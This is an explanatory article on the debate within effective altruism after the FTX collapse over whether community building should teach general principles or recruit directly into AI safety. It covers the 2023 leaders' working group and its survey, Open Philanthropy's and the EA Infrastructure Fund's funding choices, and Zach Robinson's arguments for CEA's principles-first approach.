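# Principles-first versus AI-focused community building in effective altruism after FTX

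## What is the dispute about?

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others, and the movement that acts on the answers. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, ruining the movement's most famous donor. Since then, the people who recruit for EA have argued over what to recruit people to do. Some want to teach general principles for doing good and let newcomers choose which problems to work on. Others want to bring people straight into work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

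A student organiser with a limited budget might have to choose between running an introductory EA course and running a course on AI safety (technical, policy and related work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI). According to Zach Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), CEA's own introductory programme spends three weeks on global health and animal welfare. The next three cover the thesis that this may be the most important century in history, longtermism (the view that protecting the long-run future is a leading moral priority) and risks from AI. The last weeks deal with thinking for oneself, less common causes and putting the ideas into practice. An AI safety course would start with roughly the week-four material and stay on that subject throughout. A student who cares about malaria would probably never sign up for it, but a computer scientist who might have stopped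 attending the EA course in week two would have a reason to keep coming.

### How the movement recruits

EA traces back to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes the idea as treating charity like a maths problem and asking which causes did the most good per dollar. People in the movement call the problems they might work on "cause areas", and the best known are global health, farmed animal welfare and AI risk. Over time many members moved towards AI, and a good number now work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often on safety.

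People also disagree about how far this has made EA an AI movement. Robinson told the news agency AFP in November 2026 that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis but that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety" (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). His evidence was that global health and development has for years received much more money than AI.

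Community building is the work of finding, teaching, connecting and keeping people who take EA ideas seriously. Community builders usually picture an engagement funnel in which many people hear of EA, fewer take a course or join a local group, fewer still go to a conference, and a small number change career or start giving away a serious share of their income. CEA counts people at each tier, and in *CEA is growing again* it reported growth of 20–25% at every tier in 2025, after two years of moderate decline. An organiser's choice of course affects both who enters the funnel and how they progress through it. CEA considers how well conference applicants understand EA principles, so someone who has only taken an AI safety course may have less to show when they apply.

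Three organisations matter most to the dispute. CEA runs the main conferences (EA Global), funds and advises hundreds of local groups, moderates the online EA Forum, handles interpersonal problems through a community health team, and talks to the press. 80,000 Hours, which grew out of EA, gives career advice and turned its new work towards artificial general intelligence in 2025. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest funder of EA community building. Early in his time at CEA, Robinson wrote that most of its money came from a single Open Philanthropy team that focuses mainly on risks from emerging technologies. CEA, the most public promoter of general principles, has therefore depended on a funder with a particular interest in AI.

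### FTX

By 2022, FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried was the best-known proponent of EA, according to *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried's 'effective altruism' mindset for FTX troubles* (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022). He believed in "earning to give", the idea that making a great deal of money is ethical if the goal is to give it away, and in June 2022 he promised to give away most of a fortune then estimated at $24 billion. He also had personal ties to the movement's leaders. MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, the grant-making arm of Bankman-Fried's foundation. The fund announced plans for $100 million in grants and hoped to reach as much as $1 billion in 2022. Sources differ on how much was paid out. Beaty and Gamboa report that the foundation and related nonprofits said they had donated $190 million in total, while Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried's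 Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) reports that the Future Fund alone gave more than that, with CEA among the recipients. These sums were large for a small movement, and observers had expected the fund to supply up to 40% of all EA longtermist grants that year.

In early November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw billions of dollars from FTX, which filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The Future Fund's leaders had resigned the day before, warning on the EA Forum that they would probably not be able to honour many grants they had already committed. MacAskill wrote of the goodwill that EA ideas had brought Bankman-Fried: "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed." Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, wrote that EA had either encouraged the unethical behaviour or given Bankman-Fried a convenient rationalisation for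 it, and that either was bad.

A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on 2 November 2023, on seven counts according to the New Statesman (2023), and he received a 25-year sentence. The judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). He lost his appeal in June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon (ABC News, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*). In September he took his request for a new trial to the US Supreme Court.

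### The two positions

*Principles-first* community building promotes EA's general principles ahead of any one cause. These are principles for comparing ways of helping, such as considering how many people an action helps and not favouring people who are nearby. *AI-focused* outreach presents AI risk directly and measures success mainly by how many people enter AI safety work.

The two sides differ most clearly in what they count as success. If a student finishes an organiser's course and takes a job at a malaria charity, the course worked on the principles-first view, provided the student chose the job by thinking hard about where they could help most. On the AI-focused view, the result is good but not what the course was meant to achieve. If another student goes into AI safety research and loses all interest in EA, the AI-focused organiser would count that as a complete success. The principles-first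 organiser can be glad of the result and still feel that the course failed to pass on EA's principles.

The two positions overlap more than their labels suggest. Robinson says CEA's approach is principles-first but not principles-*only*: people have to apply the principles to something, and when CEA has had to choose between causes, it has given AI safety the most attention. He also doesn't oppose recruiting for single causes. He sees CEA, 80,000 Hours and, to some extent, Open Philanthropy as sharing a portfolio in which both approaches have a place, and he isn't confident in sweeping claims that either is much better. For the large organisations, then, much of the dispute is about how to divide money and staff between the two approaches. A student organiser who can run only one course has to choose between them.

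AI-focused outreach overlaps with *field-building*, which means recruiting and training people for one field whether or not they care about the wider movement, and which need not involve EA at all. AI safety now has plenty of it. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists fellowships, residencies, policy tracks and courses for people outside the usual academic and laboratory pipelines. Most require neither a PhD nor previous publications in machine learning. A student who is curious about AI safety can now get a funded research placement without meeting anyone who mentions effective altruism. This makes it harder to argue that AI safety needs EA to bring people into the field, though it doesn't settle whether the people who come through EA are different or better.

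### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about the organiser's choice often mix three questions: which cause matters most, which message recruits best, and which name an organisation should use.

The question about causes concerns the world and one's values. It includes how likely an AI catastrophe is, whether anyone can do much about it, and how it compares with malaria or factory farming. The question about messages concerns audiences, so a person can change their answer to it without changing their mind about causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organiser who cares only about AI risk is choosing between two courses. The AI safety course would attract 20 students, four of whom would go on to work in the field. The EA course would attract 60, six of whom would go into AI safety. If the recruits are equally good, the organiser should run the EA course. If only two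 of the 60 went into AI safety, the AI safety course would be the better choice, even though the danger from AI would be the same.

Robinson's history is a real example of this pattern. A friend spent years trying to interest him in AI safety without mentioning EA, and failed. Robinson then took a research job at Open Philanthropy, attracted by its search for ways to do more good and its work on global health. He still thought of AI safety as "a delusion of privileged tech bros". He changed his mind through many hours of conversation with people who disagreed with him about causes but shared his principles, and who were often vegans giving a tenth of their income to the global poor. He now takes AI safety very seriously, and he favours principles-first outreach partly because the direct pitch didn't persuade him. He does not rank AI first, but someone who did could favour principles-first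 outreach for the same reason.

The story is weak evidence about recruitment because it comes from one person, who heads the organisation whose strategy it supports. Robinson concedes that other people aren't drawn in by abstract arguments but get excited by a specific cause. The story does show that believing AI risk is important doesn't commit anyone to presenting it first.

An organisation's name is a separate matter from its focus. It can keep "effective altruism" in its name and talk mostly about AI, or drop the words and go on teaching the same principles. 80,000 Hours has never had "EA" in its name. CEA considered changing its name but kept it. Zach, its chief executive, and Oscar, its chief of staff, set out a strategy for 2025 and 2026 under which CEA would not wind down, break up or rename itself. *Thoughts on EA, post-FTX*, an essay written largely in February 2023, harshly criticises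 EA's record and argues for promoting causes directly. But it rejects renaming the movement, arguing that this would be deceptive and would leave the risky behaviour unchanged.

Keeping the three apart makes some apparent disagreements much smaller. An animal welfare advocate and an AI researcher who disagree completely about causes might still agree about names, because both want separate AI safety groups. The researcher wants to recruit faster, and the advocate wants other people to have to deal with the next AI controversy.

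### The argument before FTX

The dispute predates FTX's collapse. Nine months earlier, Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, was already proposing that EA change its pitch. The title of his post, *Simplify EA pitches to “holy shit, x-risk”* (2022), roughly summarizes the argument. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The copy on his blog, *Post 45*, is dated 11 February 2022.

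Nanda thought that introductory courses spent too long on moral philosophy. Newcomers met controversial claims about the value of people who might live millions of years from now. Nanda doubted many of these claims and did not really think of himself as a longtermist. He held that two factual claims were enough: AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and biological risks have at least a 0.1% chance. (His own estimate for AI was nearer 10–20%.) With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of about 80 million lives, and a 0.1% chance means eight million, before counting anyone not yet born. Nanda argued that people already expect the risk of failure in bridges and planes to be far below 0.1%, so he didn't rest the case on a formal rule about maximising expected value. He wanted the philosophy moved out of the opening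 pitch because every additional claim is another chance to lose a listener.

He acknowledged the main drawback, which is that a movement that recruits people with a conclusion may not teach them the way of thinking that led to it. Early EA, he noted, could have used similar reasoning to build a "let's fight global poverty" movement that never took up longtermism, and a movement built on his pitch might likewise miss the next important cause. He was happy to accept that risk, though he still wanted people to be taught cause prioritisation and independent thinking as they became more involved. He proposed changing the message within EA but keeping the name.

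The replies already contained much of the later dispute. One reader objected that plenty of committed members don't think AI and biological risk are the point of EA, and that treating these members as a footnote was unfair and might make the movement worse at finding the right answers. Another said that a problem's size isn't enough reason to work on it without a good plan for reducing it, since some people in these fields think careless work makes matters worse. A third argued that Nanda's two claims may show that AI risk is *very* important, but that some people will need the longtermist premise he wanted to postpone to show that it is *more* important than factory farming. Nanda answered that in practice most such disagreements are about facts, and that the moral ones could wait until people had accepted the facts. He and his critics therefore disagreed about both what persuades people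 and what they were trying to persuade them of.

The FTX scandal and progress in AI changed the strength of the arguments for each approach. *Thoughts on EA, post-FTX* lists three reasons people used to give for recruiting to existential risk work through EA: EA was unusually persuasive, AI risk was too weird to pitch directly, and people who arrived for EA reasons were more trustworthy. The author thought the scandal had damaged the first and third. Readers disputed how badly, and pointed to surveys that found much milder effects than the "reputational collapse" the essay assumed. The second reason has weakened most. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2026 *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The idea behind an AI safety course no longer seems strange to most students, as it did when Nanda wrote. By March 2023, senior people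 from the movement's main organisations had formed a working group to discuss how far to shift towards AI.

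## What did movement leaders decide after the collapse?

### The 2023 working group

Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, convened the working group in March 2023. He invited Claire Zabel and James Snowden from Open Philanthropy, Max Dalton and Nicole Ross from CEA, Niel Bowerman from 80,000 Hours, and William MacAskill. Another Open Philanthropy employee staffed the group, bringing it to eight people, half of them from the movement's largest funder. They discussed whether EA should recruit less under its own name and more on behalf of particular causes.

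The group met only twice. Members had exchanged memos beforehand and gathered a little evidence on how FTX's collapse had changed how important audiences saw EA. They found it harder than expected to identify disagreements that would change what anybody did. They finished with an anonymous survey about ideas from the two meetings. The group made no decisions, and many of the ideas were for other people to decide on.

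Respondents rated how far the movement should shift its recruitment from EA framings towards specific causes, on a scale where 0 meant moving everything to EA framings, 5 meant keeping the current balance, and 10 meant moving everything to causes. Answers generally fell between 6 and 8, with one person answering 3, so most of the group wanted a shift towards causes. But they also agreed that a good part of EA-framed outreach still deserved support, and several worried about cutting programmes with a strong record.

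For most of the other questions, people agreed or disagreed with a statement on a scale from 0 to 10, with 5 as neutral. The table shows how many people were on each side, with the range of their answers in brackets.

| Statement | Agreed | Neither | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEA should replace at least one of its three yearly EA Global conferences with one on existential risk or AI risk | 8 (7–9) | 0 | 0 |
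| Open Philanthropy should fund promising AI safety community building generously | 7 (7–9) | 1 | 0 |
| EA should avoid big media pushes about itself for now | 7 (6–8) | 0 | 1 (4) |
| Much EA outreach understates its existential-risk motive in a problematic way | 6 (6–8) | 0 | 2 (both 3) |
| 80,000 Hours should be more explicit about its focus on longtermism and existential risk | 5 (6–10) | 1 | 2 (2–4) |
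| Open Philanthropy should start a separate programme for EA as a set of principles | 5 (6–9) | 1 | 2 (2–4) |
| CEA should give the EA Forum a name without "EA" in it | 3 (6–8) | 0 | 5 (1–4) |
| CEA should run only conferences about specific causes or topics | 3 (6–9) | 0 | 5 (1–4) |
| Funders should stop paying EA group organisers | 0 | 1 | 7 (1–3) |
| CEA should stop running EA Global, at least in its current form | 0 | 0 | 8 (1–3) |
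| People in EA should stop using the term "effective altruism" | 0 | 0 | 8 (0–3) |

The proposal to replace one conference had a mean score of 7.9 and was the group's most concrete recommendation. People seem to have agreed mainly because they wanted to learn from trying it, and they were less united on whether it would be a good permanent change. CEA then tried a Bay Area conference on global catastrophic risks in 2024. Three people would have gone further and had CEA run only cause-specific conferences. They still opposed ending EA Global, presumably because they thought an EA conference was better than none.

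The group also rated the damage that FTX and related events had done to the EA brand, from 0 (none) to 10 (catastrophic). Answers ranged from 3 to 6 with a mean of 4.5, slightly below the point labeled moderate. If the people who wanted change thought the damage was moderate, it was probably not their only reason. The group also met because AI was progressing rapidly and the public increasingly accepted worries about it. One forum reader, who had argued for separate AI safety outreach before FTX fell, thought the scandal mattered much less than the new interest in AI.

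Six of the eight agreed that a significant share of EA outreach played down how much concern about existential risk motivated it, and that this was a problem. This is awkward for the movement because these people funded or ran much of that outreach. Suppose a student signs up for a course on how to do good, but its funder mainly hopes that students will end up working on AI. An openly AI-focused course would be more honest, but so would an EA course whose organiser told students who was paying for it and why. The finding therefore supports disclosure at least as much as changing the syllabus. Five people wanted 80,000 Hours to be more explicit about its priorities, which it became in 2025.

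A survey of eight insiders is decent evidence of what some of the people who controlled the movement's money and programmes thought in 2023, but it collected opinions rather than results, so it is poor evidence about which kind of outreach works. One person changing their score by four points would move the mean by half a point. Anonymity probably made respondents more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the three votes for renaming the Forum came from CEA, which runs it, or from CEA's funder.

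A larger survey that August gave similar results. CEA surveyed the 45 people invited to its Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for those who work on building the movement, and 41 replied. On a scale from 1 to 7, they averaged 4.7 on whether to focus more on building particular fields than on building EA, but only 3.1 on replacing all the EA Global conferences with cause-specific ones. The survey doesn't independently confirm the working group's views, because at least seven of the group's eight members were invited to the forum. In a separate anonymous survey, 23 invitees rated how far their organisation's priorities ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy, and the average was 4.4 out of 7. The average for deference to CEA was 2.1. If those ratings are right, the four working group members from other organisations may not have formed their opinions entirely independently of the four at Open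 Philanthropy.

None of the eight ran a local EA group. An organiser at EA NYC, the New York group, objected to this when the results came out. The organiser argued that local organisers deal directly with hundreds of people at every stage of involvement, and said this experience had radically changed the organiser's own view of the value of cause-specific work. The organiser also feared that funders would let established groups wither and set up new cause-specific ones instead of asking the established groups to take on the new work. The co-head of the Dutch national organisation made a similar complaint about the Meta Coordination Forum, and one of the forum's planners conceded that they might not have struck the right balance.

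Local organisers have jobs to protect, so their support for funding local organisers counts for somewhat less. The executives in the working group had a similar interest in protecting their organisations. But the organisers had also seen how newcomers responded to both kinds of pitch, and the working group had little evidence of that kind. Another reader asked whether "cause-specific" was a euphemism for "AI safety", and whether a funder should be leading a discussion about the movement's future.

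### Open Philanthropy's spending

The working group planned no next steps of its own. Zabel's team at Open Philanthropy, which funded EA community building from a longtermist point of view, already expected to spend proportionally more on field-building for specific longtermist causes and less on EA. It still planned to put meaningful money into EA and hadn't decided how far to shift. The team had begun this change independently of the group, whose discussions gave it some useful things to think about.

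The team also dropped "Effective Altruism" from its name. According to Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*, the renamed team aims to increase the number of people who try to prevent catastrophes, with a special focus on biosecurity and advanced AI. It has made more than 1,270 grants worth over $440 million, including more than $70 million to CEA. In a separate call, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, Open Philanthropy invited organisations and individuals to apply for funding for AI-related training, mentorship, events, groups, podcasts and magazines. It was also interested in projects that would bring in people from outside computer science. A student organiser who wanted to run an AI safety course could apply without any connection to EA.

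Berger became sole chief executive of Open Philanthropy in July 2023. The following March, he wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) that the organization aimed to roughly double its spending on global catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find good enough projects.

FTX's collapse affected his reasoning through its effect on funding. Before the collapse, Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give tens of billions of dollars to the same areas. Without the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy's estimate of future funding for those areas fell by more than half. Where it lacks clear data, Open Philanthropy assumes that the returns to grants are logarithmic. If the good done by total funding *F* is *k* log *F*, the next dollar does about *k*/*F* of good, so halving the total doubles the value of the next dollar. On this reasoning, the collapse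 was a reason to spend more on AI safety and biosecurity, regardless of its effect on EA's reputation.

Berger's other main reason was that rapid advances had raised his estimate of how much AI would transform the world, and that governments had become much more willing to act on the risks. He also wanted to avoid the rashness of FTX-era spending, so Open Philanthropy kept the higher standard for catastrophic-risk grants that it had adopted after the collapse.

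The doubling covered the whole catastrophic-risk portfolio, including technical research and pandemic prevention, so we can't tell from it how much extra money went to recruitment. In 2023 Open Philanthropy had expanded this work mostly by hiring staff, and grants had not grown much. Berger was also thinking about how Open Philanthropy should relate to EA. Many of its programmes had little connection with the movement, and he hoped to keep the benefits of funding EA while gaining a little more independence from a community and brand that Open Philanthropy didn't control and didn't want to.

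### The EA Infrastructure Fund

The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which makes grants to EA groups, research and services, moved in the opposite direction. It is one of four funds run by EA Funds, which channels donations from individuals. Until 2023, EAIF was barely separate from Open Philanthropy, which supplied much of its budget, paid for all of EA Funds' operations and employed EAIF's chair. That August, Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, announced a separation in *EA Funds organisational update* (2023). The chair would step down. Instead of making a fixed grant, Open Philanthropy would give EAIF $2 for every $1 from other donors for six months, up to $3.5 million. Parikh expected about $67,000 a month in donations, or $200,000 with the match, but thought EAIF could spend $800,000 a month on worthwhile projects.

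EAIF now needed individual donors, and it had trouble explaining what their money would fund. In December, Parikh and Zhang (2023) noted that it had made 499 grants worth about $18.9 million since the start of 2020, for work as varied as local EA groups, rationality meetups, global health fundraising and AI safety retreats. Its managers had to compare careers spent helping people now with careers spent protecting the long-run future, and Parikh found it hard to judge whether the managers were choosing well.

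Parikh and Zhang proposed that EAIF focus on principles-first EA. It would fund research that compares causes, communities of people aiming to do a great deal of good, and tools that help them reason. They thought FTX had hurt EA's reputation less than it might seem. They also worried about a coordination problem in which each of the organisations that sustained EA might prioritise direct work, even if collectively they would have wanted more support for principles-first EA.

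Under this plan, EAIF could fund the student organiser's EA course but not the AI safety course. It would also turn away animal welfare groups, global health societies and organisations that raise money only for global health charities. Parikh and Zhang advised people with cause-specific projects to try the fund for that cause, such as the Long-Term Future Fund for AI safety. Some cases were hard to place. They thought a group for professionals in an American tech hub should go to the Long-Term Future Fund if it mostly discussed AI safety, but stay with EAIF if it discussed EA more broadly.

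The plan's exclusion of every single-cause project affected global health most, because AI safety had better-funded alternatives. A reader pointed out that AI safety and animal welfare groups could apply to another fund, but the Global Health and Development Fund mostly gave larger grants to established organisations and wasn't accepting applications. Someone from EA Funds agreed that this was the plan's most important short-term problem. They also thought that donors to the global health fund might feel betrayed if much of their money went to community building, and that few good grantmakers wanted to evaluate such projects. In another reply, someone questioned whether community building for global health could compete with giving to the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator.

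EAIF kept the new focus but didn't develop it much further. Parikh and Zhang had planned to define the vision and its measures of success more clearly in early 2024, then run a three-month trial. Later that year, fund manager Harri reported that EAIF was happy with its focus and had no current plans to clarify it. More people had joined the two who were working on the fund in February, but most of them gave it about five hours a week. Harri worked about 20 hours and was the main person with time for anything besides assessing applications. The priority was to answer applicants on time. Harri was a little conflicted about leaving the vision as it was, since knowing which grants to focus on remained one of the fund's main challenges.

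EAIF was also too small to offset a change at Open Philanthropy. Around the time of the December plan, it had granted $1.39 million to 41 projects over nine and a half months. According to *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement*, EA Funds rejoined CEA in mid-2025 and then began looking for a new head of EAIF.

### CEA chooses a leader and a direction

CEA was looking for a new leader at the time. The boards of Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed both CEA and 80,000 Hours, put Zabel, Dalton and Michelle Hutchinson in charge of the search. In spring 2023, they wrote in *Suggest candidates for CEA's next Executive Director* that they would welcome candidates who wanted to make big changes, such as focusing CEA on particular causes, closing programmes or changing its name. They thought that much of CEA's past work had been highly effective, but that alternatives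 such as community building for specific causes might do even more good. They were also open to someone who would build on what CEA was already doing. Candidates didn't need to have worked in EA or to be wholehearted fans of the community.

The search drew heavily on the same few people as the working group. Zabel and Dalton sat on both the working group and the search committee, and Snowden advised the committee. Another adviser, whom the committee didn't name, worked outside EA and had a principles-first view of how to choose causes.

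One forum reader asked to comment on any major change of strategy before CEA committed to it. Dalton replied that the committee had briefly discussed asking candidates to post their visions on the Forum, probably anonymously, but disagreed about whether this made sense. At the end of August, Zabel, Dalton and Hutchinson reported over 400 nominations and more than 25 applications in *Progress report on CEA's search for a new CEO* (2023). About 20 candidates had begun to develop a strategic vision for CEA. Some proposed fairly radical departures, while around half stayed closer to the existing approach. Some of the top candidates wanted big changes, but the committee kept the details private to protect the candidates and leave its own options open. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any serious candidate proposed turning CEA into an AI organisation.

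The search prompted at least one public proposal about AI. *CEA should invest in helping altruists navigate advanced AI* (2023) proposed work broader than AI safety. It suggested that CEA help altruists think through questions such as whether rapid AI progress should change how they compare malaria nets with long-term economic growth. It also suggested discussing the possibility that AI was a bubble.

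Late in 2023 the boards chose Zach Robinson to lead CEA. He had been running Effective Ventures' US arm and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. During the search, sceptical forum users had correctly predicted that an insider would be chosen. They also expected only modest changes, and based both predictions on CEA's dependence on Open Philanthropy and the committee's apparent comfort with the status quo. A member of the committee acknowledged that Robinson had been among the five to ten most promising people at the start, and that the committee had spent too much time on the process. CEA's outgoing head had also admired Robinson's ideas about principles-first EA at the Meta Coordination Forum, so at least some of the people involved knew he leaned towards that approach.

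Zach Robinson, who became CEO of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in February 2024, announced on 20 August that it would stay principles-first. He thought general principles drew in people that single-cause outreach would miss and helped the movement adapt. He presented this as continuity and didn't expect to make big changes. But when he asked longer-serving staff what "principles-first" meant at CEA, he found no consensus. He explained his own version mostly through examples from CEA's programmes, such as the Forum, where moderators don't accept or reject posts based on the cause they discuss.

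Zach and Oscar later wrote that the board and the search committee had both been open to other directions, and that CEA had chosen a principles-first approach over becoming an AI organisation or reorganising itself around other specific causes. In *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), Robinson called the recommitment to this approach the first major strategic decision of his time in charge.

CEA deliberately put off growing EA in 2024 while it hired more than 20 people and cut its spending by $5.9 million, or 24%, mostly by running cheaper events. Its principles-first approach didn't reduce its dependence on funding from Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk team. Robinson wrote that he would probably feel it was wrong to spend that team's grants on a conference purely about animal welfare, and that CEA had to show progress on the measures its funders cared about if it wanted more money.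 He hoped to find a wider range of donors over time. In August 2024 he didn't yet know whether Open Philanthropy would keep funding CEA through one team or split the cost among several.

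## What is the case for promoting general principles?

Zach Robinson built his August 2024 post around four principles that he and others think characterise EA's way of doing good.

*Scope sensitivity* means caring about how many are helped, so that saving a thousand lives is much more important than saving ten. Robinson thinks animal sanctuaries lack it. They look after many species, but campaigns to change how companies treat animals probably help vastly more animals per dollar.

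*Scout mindset* means trying to find out what is true instead of defending what one already believes. Suppose a student organiser has recommended a charity for a year, and then a new trial shows that it achieves much less than people thought. An organiser with a scout mindset would check the trial no more harshly than if it had favoured the charity, and would tell the group about the result.

*Impartiality* means helping those who need it most, whether or not they are nearby or resemble the giver. It applies only to the resources a person has chosen to spend on helping others, so it doesn't require parents to treat their children like strangers. Robinson cites the Gates Foundation's programme for US schools as an example of giving that lacks impartiality. The programme is highly data-driven, but he suspects that it helps American pupils rather than Nigerian ones because Gates lives in America.

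*Recognition of tradeoffs* means accepting that time and money spent helping in one way can't be spent helping in another. For example, CEA cut back on meals and snacks at its conferences because it thought the money would do more good elsewhere, though it knew this might make the conferences less pleasant.

An organiser could teach all four without telling anyone what to work on. Robinson gives three arguments for doing so.

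### Reaching people whom no single cause would attract

His argument about outreach runs roughly as follows:

1. Some talented people ask a general question, such as how to do more good with their career or donations, before they care about any particular cause.
2. Outreach for particular causes would never catch the attention of many of these people.
3. Many of them do valuable work once EA's principles have drawn them in.
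4. So a movement that promoted only causes would lose valuable people.

The first and third premises have decent support, since thousands of people have changed their careers or donations after encountering EA ideas. The second is much harder to check because it concerns what people would have done if they had encountered a different message. Robinson himself presents it as a worry. Someone who asks the general question might also sign up for an AI safety course if that were the course offered.

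Robinson's route into AI safety fits the argument well in one respect. He wanted a career helping others as much as he could. Before he joined Open Philanthropy, he had never heard of EA, had no particular interest in any part of global health, and told the recruiter that he didn't want a job that would make him specialise in one subject.

But he came in through a job, not an introductory course or a local group. His story therefore suggests that an employer that compares causes can attract people like him, but it is weaker evidence that an EA course can. In addition, his friend's direct pitch failed at a time when AI risk sounded much stranger than it does now.

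Broader evidence comes from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, which asked people whether they now prioritised a different cause from the one they favoured when they first became involved. Of the 1,944 who answered, 42% did. Respondents also had to choose a single broad cause. Among those who chose the long-term future, a category that includes AI risk, 55% had changed cause since joining. A course only about AI might have missed those who arrived with another priority, but the survey didn't ask whether they would have responded to a direct pitch, so we can't tell how many.

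### Changing priorities as knowledge changes

Robinson's second argument is that people who hold general principles can change their priorities as the world and our knowledge of it change. People recruited to a cause are more likely to stay with it. A movement that can't predict its next important problem should therefore keep a community that would notice the problem and start working on it. He thinks a community focused purely on making AI safe would be much less able to deal with other problems from new technology, such as how to govern a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI) or whether digital minds can feel.

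In a simple model, the argument depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the probability that a more important problem appears while there is still time to work on it. Let *s* be the extra share of members who would move to it because they came in through principles rather than through AI. Let *g* be the extra good each of them would do by moving, as a multiple of the good a typical AI-focused recruit does. Adaptability then adds about *p* × *s* × *g* per member. With invented values of 30%, 20% and 5, that is 0.3, or 30% of the good a typical AI-focused recruit does. The two approaches would then do equal good per member if principles-first recruits did 30% less good than AI-focused recruits before counting adaptability.

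Hardly anyone would say that *p* is zero, but there is more doubt about *s*. In its favour, Robinson points to the movement's record of taking up farmed animal campaigns, pandemics and AI safety early, which he credits to its scout mindset and its attention to neglected problems. That is a good record, but much of it is old. Parikh and Zhang admitted in their December 2023 plan for the EA Infrastructure Fund that EA hadn't recently done much "noticing what is important to work on", and they didn't think many people had lately tried to gather thoughtful people to do this. They saw this as a reason to fund such work, but it also casts doubt on whether teaching the principles produces it automatically. MacAskill warns in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that a "principles-first" framing can become a cover for sticking with existing causes.

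People who notice a new problem also won't necessarily switch to working on it. One member who works outside AI wrote on the EA Forum that many others like them already agree that AI is the most important issue. They have PhDs, jobs and social networks in other fields, often because they followed EA advice from a decade ago, and they don't plan to start again. The member did think that the average college student discovering EA today should focus on AI.

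If established members rarely switch causes, the movement adapts mainly through newcomers and donors. An AI-focused movement could adapt in part by changing what it tells newcomers, and a small group of researchers who compare causes might be enough to notice when it should. The case for a large principles-first community is stronger if many people have to change direction quickly, or if people who had signed up only for AI would ignore the researchers' conclusions.

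Robinson's examples are also fairly easy for an AI-focused movement to notice and work on. People who work on AI safety would probably be among the first to hear about digital minds, and many of their skills would transfer. A problem unrelated to AI would better illustrate what such a movement might miss.

### Learning from people in other causes

The third argument is that people who share principles but work on different causes benefit from meeting. They can give one another practical help because they know different things, and they have reason to re-examine their own conclusions because others have reached different ones from the same values. Robinson concludes that a mixed community will make better decisions than separate ones, and that its members are much more likely to have their choice of cause challenged than someone who joins an anti-malaria campaign.

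Robinson gives a real example of this practical help. AI safety advocates have asked animal welfare advocates for advice about regulation and about campaigns to get AI companies to adopt safety measures voluntarily. The animal welfare advocates had already won many campaigns against companies that keep hens in cages. Robinson thinks the two groups probably wouldn't have worked together without EA. He may be right, but an AI safety organisation can also hire a campaigner or ask one for advice, so this benefit alone wouldn't justify a whole shared movement.

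To support the claim about changing minds, he cites the 42% figure and infers that probably at least thousands of people have changed cause. About 810 respondents said they had, so he is assuming many people who didn't take the survey also changed.

People who switched causes mostly moved in one direction. Rethink Priorities found that 57% of the switchers who named their old priority had started with global poverty. Slightly more than half of all switchers chose the long-term future when they had to pick one broad cause. Of the people who chose global poverty, 84% had never switched. If people from different causes were correcting one another about equally, we would expect more of them to move the other way. But we would also see mostly one-way movement if the arguments for protecting the long-term future were better. People who said they were highly engaged in EA were more likely to have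 switched, which is consistent with both good arguments and social pressure.

The survey also wouldn't include anyone who changed their mind and left the movement. *EA Survey 2020* gives a similar warning about the fall in global poverty's average rating since 2015 and the rise in the ratings of AI risk and animal welfare. Those trends might reflect who joined and who left rather than anyone changing their mind. Asking individuals about their own history, as the 2019 survey did, avoids part of this problem but relies on their memory.

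Some of the switching may instead have come from organisers' funding incentives. Harri Besceli managed CEA's grants to local groups from 2018 to 2021. The programme judged groups mainly by case studies of members who had gone on to potentially impactful jobs. Besceli (2026), in *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA*, calls this a mistake. Organisers were giving students career advice while their own funding depended on which careers the students chose. Besceli says it's difficult to tell exactly what effect this had, but organisers had these incentives at the time of the 2019 survey.

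A community builder in Switzerland disagreed with Besceli's wider complaint that EA leads people towards conclusions it has already reached. They argued that a science teacher can explain how greenhouse gases cause climate change and still teach students to question things. Another reader asked whether EA's answers deserved as much confidence as cell biology. The community builder said no, and suggested economics or conservation biology as a closer comparison. This seems a reasonable defence of teaching conclusions, as long as the teacher also gives students the best arguments against them. But the defence makes the 42% figure less impressive, because students who accept what their teacher says haven't necessarily corrected anyone or been corrected.

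### What Robinson concedes

Robinson is enthusiastic about principles-first work, but his firmest conclusion is only that it deserves some place in the portfolio. A funder could accept that conclusion and still give it anywhere from a tenth of the budget to most of it.

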